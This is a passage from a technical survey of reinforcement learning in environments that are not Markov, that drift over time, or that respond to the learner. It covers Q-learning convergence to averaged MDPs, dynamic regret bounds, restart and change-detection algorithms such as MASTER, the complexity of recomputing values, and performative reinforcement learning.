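- for each pair, the share of visits that lead to each next state s′ converges to some number P̄(s′ | s, a).

The table then converges with probability 1 to the solution of

Q̄(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) max over b of Q̄(s′, b).

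The second and third conditions hold if the process is asymptotically ergodic and every state-action pair takes up a positive share of the run. A process is asymptotically ergodic if the average of any function of the state, action, reward and next state settles at a fixed value along a single run. The statistics can still change over time, so the strictly alternating two-arm clock qualifies.

The classical proof does not carry over, because it needs deviations that have mean zero given the past. In the clock example, A's reward is 0.5 above its average on every even step, so the deviation is predictable. To avoid this requirement, Kara and Yüksel first evaluate the next state with Q̄ instead of the learner's current table, which makes each target a fixed function of the reward and the next state. With step size 1/(n + 1), the estimate is a plain average of these targets, apart from a vanishing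 share for the starting value, and by assumption that average converges to Q̄(s, a). The real targets use the current table, so they differ from the substitutes by at most γ times the table's largest error. The long-run error then shrinks to zero as in the classical proof.

The price is a stricter condition on exploration, because the agent's choices must also produce stable averages.

### Which average the learner finds

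Kara and Yüksel give the example of a machine that is either working or broken, which the agent may repair at each step. When a hidden disturbance is on, the machine will be broken at the next step whatever the agent does. When it is off, a working machine keeps working and a repair succeeds. The disturbance stays off with probability 0.9 and switches from on to off with probability 0.4, so it is off 80 per cent of the time. The reward is −1.5 for each step with a broken machine, and each repair subtracts a further 1. The discount factor is 0.7, and the agent explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to repair.

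The learner averages the two conditions separately for each state of the machine, so the weights are not 0.8 and 0.2 throughout. The disturbance is off on 90 per cent of the steps when the machine is working, but on only 53 per cent of the steps when it is broken, because a breakdown is a sign that the disturbance was on, and the disturbance tends to persist. Repairs therefore succeed with probability 0.53 in the averaged MDP.

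The resulting policy repairs the machine whenever it is broken and has a value of about −1.66. Including the previous state in the learner's state gives a policy that waits one step after a breakdown and repairs only if the machine was also broken the step before, with a value of about −1.59. A repair succeeds with probability 0.4 immediately after a breakdown and 0.6 after one step of waiting. Both policies lose 0.5 per step in the long run, so the advantage of waiting comes entirely from discounting.

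The distinction between the two sets of weights matters in the more recent *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025), which studies an environment that switches among finitely many MDPs, or modes. The modes may differ by any amount. A Markov chain that the agent neither observes nor influences determines the current mode. The chain must be able to reach every mode from every other and must not follow a fixed cycle, so the result does not cover the strict clock.

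Amiri and Magnússon state that Q-learning converges with probability 1 if the step sizes meet the classical condition and every combination of state, action and mode occurs infinitely often. They state that the limit is the optimal Q-function of an MDP whose rewards and transitions are averages over the modes, weighted by the share of time the chain spends in each. They prove a corresponding formula for the value of a fixed policy.

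These weights are correct only if the visible state carries no information about the mode. As a counterexample, suppose the visible state is a green or red light and there is only one action. The hidden mode is good or bad and stays the same with probability 0.9. The good mode gives a reward of 1 and makes the next light green with probability 0.9, while the bad mode gives a reward of 0 and makes the next light red with probability 0.9. Each mode occurs half the time, so the published formula gives both lights a value of 5 at γ = 0.9. But when the light is green, the current mode is good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average reward is therefore 0.82 under a green light and 0.18 under a red one. With step size 1/(n + 1), the limit given by Kara and Yüksel's theorem is 5.59 for green and 4.41 for red.

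The learner in this example still converges, but to a different table from the published one. The error arises because Amiri and Magnússon treat the next state and the next mode as independent, although both depend on the current mode. Their formula holds if the modes differ only in their rewards, or if the environment draws a new mode independently at every step. They tested it on a simulated radio link with 11 modulation schemes, 11 frequency bands and four hidden channel conditions. Over ten runs with a constant step size of 0.01, the estimated value of a fixed policy settled close to the predicted one. This can happen despite the error when state and mode are only weakly correlated.

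### How much memory recovers

Amiri and Magnússon justify ignoring the mode with a proposition that, in the worst case, no method of guessing it from past states and actions can beat chance. Their proof uses an environment whose modes all have the same transitions, and the method cannot see rewards. But in the two-arm clock, seeing a single reward is enough to identify the mode. If A just gave a reward of 1, the last step was even and B will give a reward of 1 on the next step.

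A learner that uses its last action and last reward as its state therefore faces an ordinary MDP with four states. At γ = 0.9, its Q-values converge to 10 for the right arm and 9 for the wrong one, and the greedy policy earns 1 per step. Another remedy is to learn a policy that repeats on a fixed cycle, as in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*. The cycle length has to suit the environment, and a longer cycle can do worse. On the clock, a two-step cycle can earn 1 per step. In a three-step cycle, each position falls on even and odd steps equally often, so every such policy earns 0.5 per step, no more than a learner without a cycle.

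How much a given state leaves out can be measured. Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, compare two predictions of the next observation, one based on the agent's current state and action and one based on the complete history. Suppose the probabilities that the two predictions assign to any event never differ by more than ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then the limit of Q-learning differs from the optimal Q-function for an agent with complete memory by at most

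ε/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1. The bound can be very loose. For example, in a version of the clock that randomly fails to advance on one step in a hundred, someone who remembers the last reward can predict the next one with probability 0.99, while the learner without memory gives it probability 0.5. Then ε is 0.49 and the bound is 49, but the actual gap is 9.9 − 5 = 4.9.

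Chandak and colleagues prove convergence under stronger conditions than Kara and Yüksel do. The joint stream of observations and actions must be ergodic and, at least in the limit, have the same statistics at all times. The probabilities of the next observation must depend continuously on the history, which makes the distant past matter less and less. The agent must explore with a fixed policy that picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on its current state. The strict clock fails these conditions because its phase always depends on where it started, but the clock that sometimes sticks meets them. The theorem does, however, allow any step sizes that satisfy the classical condition.

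Their bound suggests choosing a state that predicts the next observation well. They trained a neural network to compress the history into such a state and passed the result to a deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. This combination learned to balance a pole on a cart without velocity data and solved two other tasks, while a deep Q-network that received the raw observations learned almost nothing. They report only one run per task, so the evidence is weak.

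A simpler choice of state is a window of recent observations and actions. Kara and Yüksel bound the loss from using a window by how much an observer's beliefs about the hidden state still depend on events before the window. *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise* (2026) applies their theorem to such a window in systems whose disturbances are correlated over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) extends the averaging result from tables to function approximation. When a learner evaluates a fixed policy, its estimates converge to the same limit as they would on a Markov process built from the long-run statistics. For Q-learning, the convergence result covers approximations that divide the possible inputs into cells.

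### Dynamics that depend on history, values that do not

Averaging is unnecessary if the changes never affect the values the learner is trying to find. *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) defines a class of problems with this property, called Q-value uniform decision processes. The probabilities and rewards may depend on the entire history, but any two histories that end in the same observed state must have the same optimal Q-value for each action.

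One of Majeed and Hutter's examples has four hidden states, no choice of action, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The learner sees only whether it is in group 0 or group 1. Group 0 contains two hidden states. One gives no reward and always leads to group 1, while the other gives a reward of about 0.24 and leads to group 1 only half the time. The extra reward exactly offsets the lower expected future reward, so both hidden states have a value of 4.74. The observed process is not an MDP, but Q-learning converges to the correct values.

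The proof uses a different Bellman operator for each history. All of these operators contract by γ and have the optimal Q-function as their fixed point. In the terms of Csáji and Monostori's theorem, the radius around the target is zero because the fixed points do not move. Majeed and Hutter assume that rewards are bounded, that the step sizes meet the classical condition, and that every observed state remains reachable under any policy. The long-run averages of rewards and transitions need not exist, and the exploring policy may change as long as it keeps trying every state-action pair.

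In a second example, an agent enters keys, and the probability that the environment accepts a correct key depends on the share it has accepted so far. The rewards contain a term that cancels this dependence. In 50 simulated runs, Q-learning found the correct values even though the transition probabilities kept changing. In both examples the reward formula includes the discount factor γ, so a learner with a different γ would generally face a problem outside the class.

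Majeed and Hutter claim that their condition is necessary and sufficient for Q-learning to converge. They prove that it is sufficient. For necessity, they argue that without the condition, a table indexed by observed states cannot represent the optimal Q-function. This rules out convergence to the optimal Q-function, but Q-learning could still converge to something else. For example, in the two-arm clock with γ = 0.9, arm A has a value of 10 on even steps and 9 on odd ones, so the condition fails, but the learner's entry for A still converges to 5.

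## Environments that keep drifting

When an environment drifts without staying near a base MDP or settling into stable averages, a learner should not converge. The optimal Q-function for step t has no limit, so any table that approaches fixed values goes out of date. The learner can still track the optimal Q-function with some error. The theory for this case concerns how small that error can be and how much reward the learner loses because of it.

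### How far a running estimate lags

In a simple example, a single quantity changes by d per step and equals d·t at step t. The learner observes it with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². After each observation, the learner moves its estimate a fraction α of the way toward the observed value.

With α = 1/t at step t, the estimate is the plain average of all observations so far. The noise averages out, but the targets d, 2d, …, td average d(t + 1)/2. The estimate therefore lags behind the current target by d(t − 1)/2, or about dt/2, which grows without bound.

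With a constant α, the lag levels off. Let e be the lag after some update. The target then moves by d, which widens the gap to e + d, and the next update multiplies that gap by 1 − α. The lag stops changing when e = (1 − α)(e + d), which gives e = d(1 − α)/α, or about d/α for small α. The noise never disappears, however. As with a constant step size in the classical setting, its variance levels off at ασ²/(2 − α), or about ασ²/2 for small α.

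A larger α reduces the lag and increases the noise. The mean squared error is about

d²/α² + ασ²/2,

and it is smallest when α³ = 4d²/σ², that is, when α = (2d/σ)^(2/3). For d = 0.001 and σ = 1, the best α is about 0.016. The table uses the approximate formulas, and its last column is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Step size | Lag | Standard deviation of the noise | Typical error |
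|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t, after a million steps | 500 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Even the best constant step size leaves an error of 0.11 that more data cannot reduce. In general, this minimum error is about 1.09 d^(1/3)σ^(2/3). Because it grows with the cube root of the drift rate d, the error only halves when the target drifts eight times more slowly.

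The classical theorem requires step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, which forces them to shrink to zero. Every such schedule fails under steady drift in one direction. For any gap between the estimate and its target, the step size α eventually becomes so small that each update closes less of the gap than the drift adds.

Rewards usually have a fixed range, so the mean reward cannot rise forever. Suppose it climbs from 0 to 1 at 0.001 per step, falls back at the same rate, and repeats. The plain average of all past rewards then settles near 0.5, as the results on averaging predict, and is off by 0.25 on average. A learner with a constant step size of α = 0.016 has a typical error of about 0.11, because it gives old rewards less and less weight.

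### Measuring the loss and the drift

Since no table stays right for long, guarantees for drifting environments concern reward. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, use a framework that covers many kinds of problem. In each of T rounds the learner picks a policy π and receives a reward Rₜ between 0 and 1, whose mean fₜ(π) depends on the round. A round can be a whole episode in an MDP. It can also be a single choice in a multi-armed bandit, an environment with one state where the learner only chooses among actions, or arms. The dynamic regret is

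Σ [ max over π of fₜ(π) − Rₜ ],

summed over all rounds. The comparison is demanding, because the benchmark may switch policies whenever the environment changes.

If the environment could change completely in every round, no learner could keep this sum small. The bounds therefore depend on how much the environment changes, and researchers measure that in two ways. The variation budget Δ adds up the largest change in any policy's expected reward from each round to the next:

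Δ = Σ max over π of | fₜ(π) − fₜ₊₁(π) |.

L is one plus the number of times the environment changes from one round to the next, so a stationary environment has L = 1. If an arm's average reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3 in one jump, Δ is 0.5 and L is 2. If it falls by 0.001 per round for 500 rounds, Δ is still 0.5, but L is 501. Unlike the distance from a base MDP, Δ accumulates over time, so a small fluctuation that never stops eventually pushes Δ past any fixed budget.

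### The best possible rates

Up to logarithmic factors and factors for the size of the problem, the best achievable dynamic regret is the smaller of

√(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T.

According to Wei and Luo, no learner can improve on these rates in general, even if it knows L and Δ in advance.

The formula √(LT) comes from the stationary case, where a good learner's regret over n rounds grows like √n. If T rounds are divided into L stationary stretches of equal length, the regret is on the order of √(T/L) in each stretch and L√(T/L) = √(LT) in total.

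*Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) proves a lower bound with the other rate, using an environment that changes from time to time and is stationary in between. In each stationary stretch, one state is slightly better than the others, and the learner isn't told which. The difficulty already appears in a two-armed bandit.

Suppose the environment divides a run of T rounds into stretches of w rounds. At the start of each stretch, it picks one of two arms at random and makes that arm better than the other by about 1/√w. An average of n noisy rewards is uncertain by about 1/√n, so the learner needs on the order of w rounds to tell which arm is better, and by then the stretch is over. It loses on the order of w × 1/√w = √w per stretch, or T/√w in total. Each of the T/w stretches uses up about 1/√w of the variation budget Δ, so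 Δ is about T/w^(3/2). This makes w about (T/Δ)^(2/3) and the total loss about Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3).

The running estimate leads to the same rate. If the target moves by d = Δ/T per step, the best typical error is proportional to (Δ/T)^(1/3). If the learner loses about that much reward in each of T steps, its total loss is roughly proportional to Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3).

For a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds, in which no learner can lose more than 1,000,000, the formula gives these values with all hidden factors set to 1:

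| Variation budget Δ | Average change per round | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.000001 | 11,000 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 22,500 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 47,400 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 101,000 | 0.101 |

A total change of 1, spread over a million rounds, already raises the figure elevenfold.

Steady drift is worse, because the budget grows with the length of the run. If the environment changes by d in every round, Δ is about dT and the rate becomes d^(1/3)T + √T, which is linear in T. At d = 0.001, the learner loses about 0.1 per round whether the run lasts a million rounds or a billion. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, also point out that when gradual change never stops, regret can grow more slowly than T only if the changes shrink quickly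 enough. With occasional jumps, regret can grow more slowly than T if the gaps between jumps lengthen as the run goes on.

These rates describe the worst case, in which the learner cannot predict the next change. The lower bound relies on an environment that picks the better arm at random each time. But dt in the first example is entirely predictable. A learner that knew dt changes linearly could estimate the slope, and its error would shrink to zero.

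Changes in transitions can also hurt a learner more than changes in rewards. Chen and Luo study a learner that incurs a cost, or negative reward, at each step until it reaches a goal. Let B be the largest expected total cost of an optimal policy from any state. In their lower bound, a unit of change in the transition probabilities counts B² times as much as a unit of change in the rewards, so with B = 10 it counts a hundred times as much. They found the square surprising because a unit of change in the transitions shifts the optimal value only B times as much as a unit of change in the rewards.

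### Restarts and sliding windows

The simplest method for a drifting environment is to run an algorithm designed for a stationary one and restart it every w rounds. Relearning loses about √w in reward per block, or T/√w over the run. Within a block, the error from old data is at most the drift in that block, which loses about wΔ more over the run. The two losses are equal at w = (T/Δ)^(2/3), the same block length as in the lower bound, and the total loss is of the optimal order Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). With T = 1,000,000, the best block length is 10,000 rounds for Δ = 1 and 100 for Δ = 1,000.

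A sliding window keeps the last w observations and drops the rest, which leads to a similar trade-off. A constant step size α works like a soft-edged window about 1/α observations long. The analysis is harder when the learner uses function approximation. Wei and Luo report that several papers on linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of known features, relied on a flawed proof to claim the optimal rate for windows, discounting or restarts. The corrected bound is Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4) + √T. For Δ = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 32,600, compared with 11,000 under the claimed rate.

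Fixed schedules are wasteful when changes are few and large. A change in the middle of a block can spoil the rest of that block, so the changes can add up to about Lw to the regret. Choosing w to balance this against T/√w gives a rate of L^(1/3)T^(2/3), and Wei and Luo note that fixed restarts, windows and discount rates can do no better. With ten changes in a million rounds, L is 11 and this rate is about 22,000, while √(LT) is about 3,300. A learner can close that gap only by restarting when the environment has changed.

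RestartQ-UCB, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies scheduled restarts to Q-learning in episodes of H steps. At each restart it sets every entry of the Q-table to the highest value possible, so that untried actions look attractive and the agent explores them. It also adds a bonus to rarely tried entries and an allowance for drift. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give its number of restart periods as

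(SA)^(−1/3) Δ^(2/3) H^(−2/3) T^(1/3)

for S states, A actions and T steps in all, where Δ now adds up the changes in rewards and in transition probabilities. With four states, two actions, episodes of eight steps, Δ = 8 and a million steps, that means 50 periods of 2,500 episodes each. The learner has to know Δ to compute this.

Nonaka and colleagues identify two inefficiencies in the algorithm. It discards everything it has learned at each restart, and it restarts whether or not the environment has changed. Their partial restart keeps the learned entries and raises each one only by the largest shift that the variation budget allows. For an entry of 1 with a ceiling of 10 and an allowed shift of 0.5, the learner resumes from 1.5 instead of 10. Their adaptive restart compares the remaining reward forecast from continuing at the current rate with the forecast from relearning and then returning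 to the best rate seen so far. Suppose a learner has ten windows left, has earned up to 100 per window, and earned 20 in the window when it was first learning. Restarting would earn a forecast 920, from one window at 20 and nine at 100. The learner therefore restarts if it now earns 90 per window, which would total 900, but not if it earns 95, which would total 950.

In tests on random MDPs and on an environment with very sparse rewards, these changes reduced dynamic regret by 74 and 91 per cent relative to RestartQ-UCB. Nonaka and colleagues hope, but have not proved, that the modified algorithm keeps the spirit of the original guarantee. Under the adaptive rule, a learner whose reward has not fallen never restarts, even if an action it abandoned long ago has become much better.

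Old data can also make a learner overconfident. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that control a physical system and learn a model of how it moves. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. That measure depends on where the agent has collected data, not on the outcomes it observed there, so it shrinks as data accumulate even if the system has changed and the predictions are wrong. The running average shows the same effect. With d = 0.001 and σ = 1, a learner that assumes a fixed target would calculate a standard error of 0.01 after 10,000 observations, while its real error would be about 5.

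Iten and colleagues bound the prediction error by the stated uncertainty times a confidence factor, plus a drift term. The drift term is the total change in the system over the retained data, times a coefficient that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of retained episodes. Dropping old episodes therefore reduces the drift term but increases the uncertainty. They prove dynamic regret bounds for agents that empty their data buffer at regular intervals or keep only the most recent episodes. In a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly lost strength, both kinds of agent recovered, while an agent that trained on all its data did not adapt.

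### Detecting change without knowing how much there will be

A designer rarely knows Δ or L before the run begins. Wei and Luo's algorithm MASTER reaches the optimal rates without either value. It runs a base learner that works well in a stationary environment, and it determines when to restart that learner.

The base learner must supply an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward in each round. In a stationary environment, this estimate must, with high probability, be at least the true best reward and exceed the rewards received over t rounds by an average of at most some ρ(t), typically of order 1/√t. Many algorithms for bandits and MDPs meet these conditions because they explore by favouring actions that could plausibly be best.

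A change for the worse is easy to detect because rewards fall below the learner's estimates. But a learner that has run for a long time rarely pulls a neglected arm, so it may take much longer to detect that the arm has improved. MASTER therefore starts new copies of the base learner from time to time, which explore every arm again.

The algorithm works in blocks of 2ⁿ rounds, with n growing by one after each completed block. At the start of a block it schedules one copy for the entire block. It also divides the block into equal slots of every shorter length 2ᵐ and places a copy in each slot with probability ρ(2ⁿ)/ρ(2ᵐ). For a block of 1,024 rounds and ρ(t) = 1/√t, the schedule looks like this:

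| Length of copy | Slots | Probability per slot | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 |

Intermediate lengths follow the same pattern. When several copies cover the same round, the shortest one chooses the policy and learns from the result. The others pause and later resume from their saved state. Short copies can detect only large changes but do so quickly, while long copies can detect small ones. The probabilities keep the total regret from this extra exploration to the same order as the base learner's own regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

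MASTER restarts from scratch if either of two tests detects a change. The improvement test runs whenever a copy finishes and compares the copy's average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. In a stationary environment, even the lowest estimate should be at least the best achievable reward, so if the copy's average is clearly higher, the environment must have changed. The shortfall test runs in every round and checks whether the rewards in the block are, on average, too far below the estimates.

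Wei and Luo prove that if the base learner has regret of order √t, then with high probability the dynamic regret of MASTER is at most on the order of √(LT) or Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller. With an optimistic form of Q-learning as the base learner, the first rate becomes √(H⁵SALT) over T episodes of H steps. For four states, two actions, ten steps per episode and no changes, this rate is about 890,000 over a million episodes, before logarithmic factors, out of a possible loss of 10 million.

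The result is weaker for an agent that learns in one unbroken run, like the pump agent. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes a pump that can burn out. To get the optimal rates, the agent must also know either L and Δ or an upper limit on the travel time between any two states. Without that knowledge, the bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million steps.

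### How long a run the tests need

The proof of MASTER's bound sets the thresholds of both tests high enough to make false alarms unlikely. Gerogiannis and colleagues worked out how high they are. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can ever measure a discrepancy above 1. The improvement test requires a discrepancy of at least

54 (log₂T + 1) ln(T/δ) ρ(t),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and ρ(t) is at least 1/√t. For this threshold to drop to 1, √T has to exceed 54(log₂T + 1) ln T even if δ is close to 1. That first happens at about 1.24 billion steps. At one step per second, this would take 39 years.

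Their theorem gives that figure for both tests, but it applies only to the improvement test. The shortfall test has a threshold one third as high, and the same calculation gives it a limit of about 80 million steps. Both limits are generous because they assume a failure probability close to 1, which no one would accept. With δ = 1/T, they rise to about 460 million steps for the shortfall test and 6.8 billion for the improvement test. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate a minimum of 143 billion steps using the functions that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit. If the discrepancies range only up to 0.1, 313 billion steps are needed even under the most favourable assumptions.

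The regret bound has a similar problem. With constants and logarithms included, it is at least

24 (log₂T + 1) ln T × √T × (1 + 15 ln T).

For a million steps, the bound is about 1.4 billion, although no learner can lose more than a million. The bound stays above T, the number of steps, and so is uninformative until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴, which would take more than twelve years at a million steps per second.

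On shorter runs, MASTER starts fresh copies at random and never restarts because of a change. Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this on five-armed bandits, in runs of up to 100,000 steps with 4,000 repetitions. MASTER detected no change in any setting, including one with 3,163 changes. Its regret was close to that of a simple algorithm that restarts with probability 0.05 at every step.

The experiments compared MASTER with learners that use quickest change detection, a family of statistical methods for detecting a change in a data stream soon after it happens. With 101 evenly spaced changes, each shifting some arms' average rewards by 0.1 to 0.4, two such learners flagged about 69 and 83 changes. The learners with quickest change detection had the lowest regret overall, and in nearly every case they also beat a restart schedule that used knowledge of how often changes occur. The theorem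 had already shown that MASTER's tests could not trigger in runs this short, so the experiments mainly show how much performance suffers when the tests don't trigger.

The order of MASTER's bound still holds despite the critique. Lowering the thresholds could make the tests trigger at useful times, but the proof would no longer cover the modified algorithm. Change detection is also limited as a replacement, because its successes here are on bandits with abrupt changes, and Gerogiannis and colleagues leave extending it to general reinforcement learning for future work.

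### The cost of recomputing values

So far the difficulty has been statistical, because the learner must find out what changed. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asked what remains difficult when an algorithm knows every change exactly. They consider an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each update changes the transition probabilities for one action in one state, moving some probability from one next state to another. After each update, the algorithm must report the starting state's optimal value to within a fixed accuracy.

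Their theorem is that the average time per update over a long sequence cannot be substantially less than S × A × H unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. With a million states (S), ten actions (A) and a hundred steps (H), that is on the order of a billion operations for an update that changes two probabilities. The same lower bound holds for the cruder task of telling whether the optimal value ever reaches H/4 or always stays below H/100.

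The proof turns a hard problem about sets into an MDP. Given two collections of n sets, B₁ to Bₙ and C₁ to Cₙ, whose elements all come from one small pool, the problem is to decide whether some C lies inside some B or all overlaps between a B and a C are tiny. If SETH holds, this takes nearly n² steps. In the MDP, the agent chooses one of the sets B and moves to a random element of it. Elements of the current set C lead to high reward and all others lead to none, so the optimal value is high exactly when some B contains the current C. The full construction repeats the choice over several layers to widen the difference. Because the sets are small, replacing one C with the next takes only a few updates, and slightly more than n updates are enough to go through all n sets C. An algorithm that handled each update in much less than n steps would therefore solve the set problem in much less than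 n² steps, contradicting SETH.

SETH is a hypothesis about k-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under SETH, no algorithm is much faster when k is large. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. In 2023, Papadimitriou and Peng described SETH as widely accepted.

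In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The article includes an interview with three computer scientists, two of whom had proposed the hypothesis. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) implies this weaker one, so any disproof of the weaker one also disproves SETH. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports OpenAI's claim that its model found an algorithm that counts the solutions of k-SAT formulas in less than exponential time for any fixed k, which would also contradict SETH directly. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, and Anthropic's paper also comes with Lean files, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini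 Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026).

If SETH is false, Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is still correct, but it gives no lower bound on the time per update. Disproving SETH would not provide a fast way to update values, because the proof shows only that fast updates would solve the set problem quickly, not that a fast algorithm for k-SAT would yield fast updates. The lower bound would hold without SETH if someone showed by other means that the set problem takes nearly n² steps. Papadimitriou and Peng took their theorem as a sign that restarting may be better than updating, and that argument depends on the same condition.

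Two of their observations do not depend on SETH. First, an algorithm that stores its policy as an explicit table may have to rewrite almost all of it after one change, because a higher value in a single state can alter the best action in almost every other state. Second, adding a new action is much easier than changing an existing one. An algorithm can keep the value of the starting state accurate to within ε in time that grows polynomially with H and 1/ε. This is possible because a new action can never lower an optimal value, and a value between 0 and H can rise by ε at most H/ε times.

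## Environments that respond to the learner

The drift considered so far did not depend on the learner's policy, but in many applications the learner causes the change. Users of a recommender system adapt to what it shows them, drivers crowd onto the road that a routing program favours, and a second learning agent adjusts to the first. Such an environment can become stationary if the policy does, so convergence is possible again. It is not guaranteed, because improving the policy for the current environment also changes that environment.

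### Stable policies and best policies

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023), the deployed policy π determines the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, while the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. The resulting MDP is written M(π). A policy π is performatively stable if it is optimal in M(π). It is performatively optimal if no other policy earns more reward when each policy runs in the MDP it produces.

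Their example of the difference has one state and two actions. A policy takes action a with probability θ, and the rewards are ½ − cθ for a and ½ + cθ for b, where c is a small positive number. The policy's expected reward per step is therefore ½ + cθ(1 − 2θ). Never taking a is stable, because at θ = 0 both actions give a reward of ½ and the learner has nothing to gain by changing. The best policy takes action a with probability ¼ and earns ½ + c/8 per step. With c = 0.2, the best policy earns 0.525 per step and the stable policy earns 0.5.

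The gap can be much larger. Suppose a shop can serve each customer carefully or carelessly, and its reputation determines how many customers come. If the shop serves a share θ of them carefully, careful service earns θ per step and careless service earns θ + 0.1, because it saves time. Careless service earns more at every level of reputation, so a learner that takes the environment as given always switches to careless service. The only stable policy is therefore θ = 0, which earns 0.1 per step, while always serving carefully earns 1.

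### When retraining settles

The obvious way to look for a stable policy is to retrain repeatedly. The learner deploys a policy, observes the changed environment, deploys the optimal policy for it, and repeats. This reaches the stable policy in one round in the shop, but it never settles in some other environments. For example, suppose a program sends a share θ of traffic along road A and the rest along road B, and congestion makes the reward 1 − θ on A and θ on B. If all traffic is on A, B has the higher reward, so the program moves everything to B, which makes A better, and the traffic keeps switching. The only stable policy is an even split, which retraining never reaches.

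Mandal and colleagues make the learner respond less sharply. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. From the usual objective they subtract (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)², a penalty that favours spreading the visits evenly. The number λ sets the strength of this regularisation. In the two-road example with γ = 0.9, the retrained share is

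θ′ = ½ − (θ − ½)/(10λ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, each retraining halves the distance to the even split, and a program that starts with all traffic on A moves to shares of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.4375. With λ = 0.05 the distance doubles each time until all the traffic swings from one road to the other, as it did without regularisation. The dividing line is λ = 0.1.

The general theorem requires a smooth response. When the occupancy measure changes, the rewards may change by at most εᵣ times as much and the transition probabilities by at most εₚ times as much, all in the ordinary Euclidean distance. For S states, retraining then converges to a policy that is stable for the regularised objective if

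λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Convergence is fast once the condition holds. With λ at twice the required value and γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure is within 0.01 of its limit after 31 rounds.

The required λ is enormous, however. The two-road example has one state, fixed transitions and εᵣ = 0.1, so the theorem requires λ above 24,000, although anything above 0.1 is enough. At λ = 24,000, the program converges because it hardly reacts to rewards. It would stay within about two millionths of an even split even if one road always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. Mandal and colleagues also bound the reward lost to regularisation. With a suitable λ, the limit falls short of the best policy for its own environment by an amount of order S^(3/2)(εᵣ + Sεₚ)/(1 − γ)⁶, and at γ = 0.9 the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ alone is a million. A similar bound limits the gap to the performatively optimal policy.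 Both bounds go to zero as the environment's response does, so they are informative only for environments that barely react. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the sensitivity assumptions behind repeated optimisation as strong.

The learner doesn't have to solve each new environment completely to converge. Mandal and colleagues proved convergence for a learner that takes one gradient step per round, with step size 1/λ, if the transitions respond weakly enough to its policy. They also covered a learner that has only samples from the changed environment. This learner needs many samples, and its deployed policy has to visit the states and actions that matter for the next policy.

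In the experiments, a learner steered an actor across a grid while other agents could override the actor's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. A parameter β determined how sharply the other agents reacted to differences in value. With λ = 1, retraining did not converge when β was 200. With β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased.

### When the response takes time

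Users rarely adapt to a new policy immediately. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each round's rewards and transitions depend on both the deployed policy and the previous round's rewards and transitions. The paper assumes that the dependence on the previous environment is a contraction with a factor ε below 1, so if the learner keeps its policy, the environment approaches a limit that depends only on that policy.

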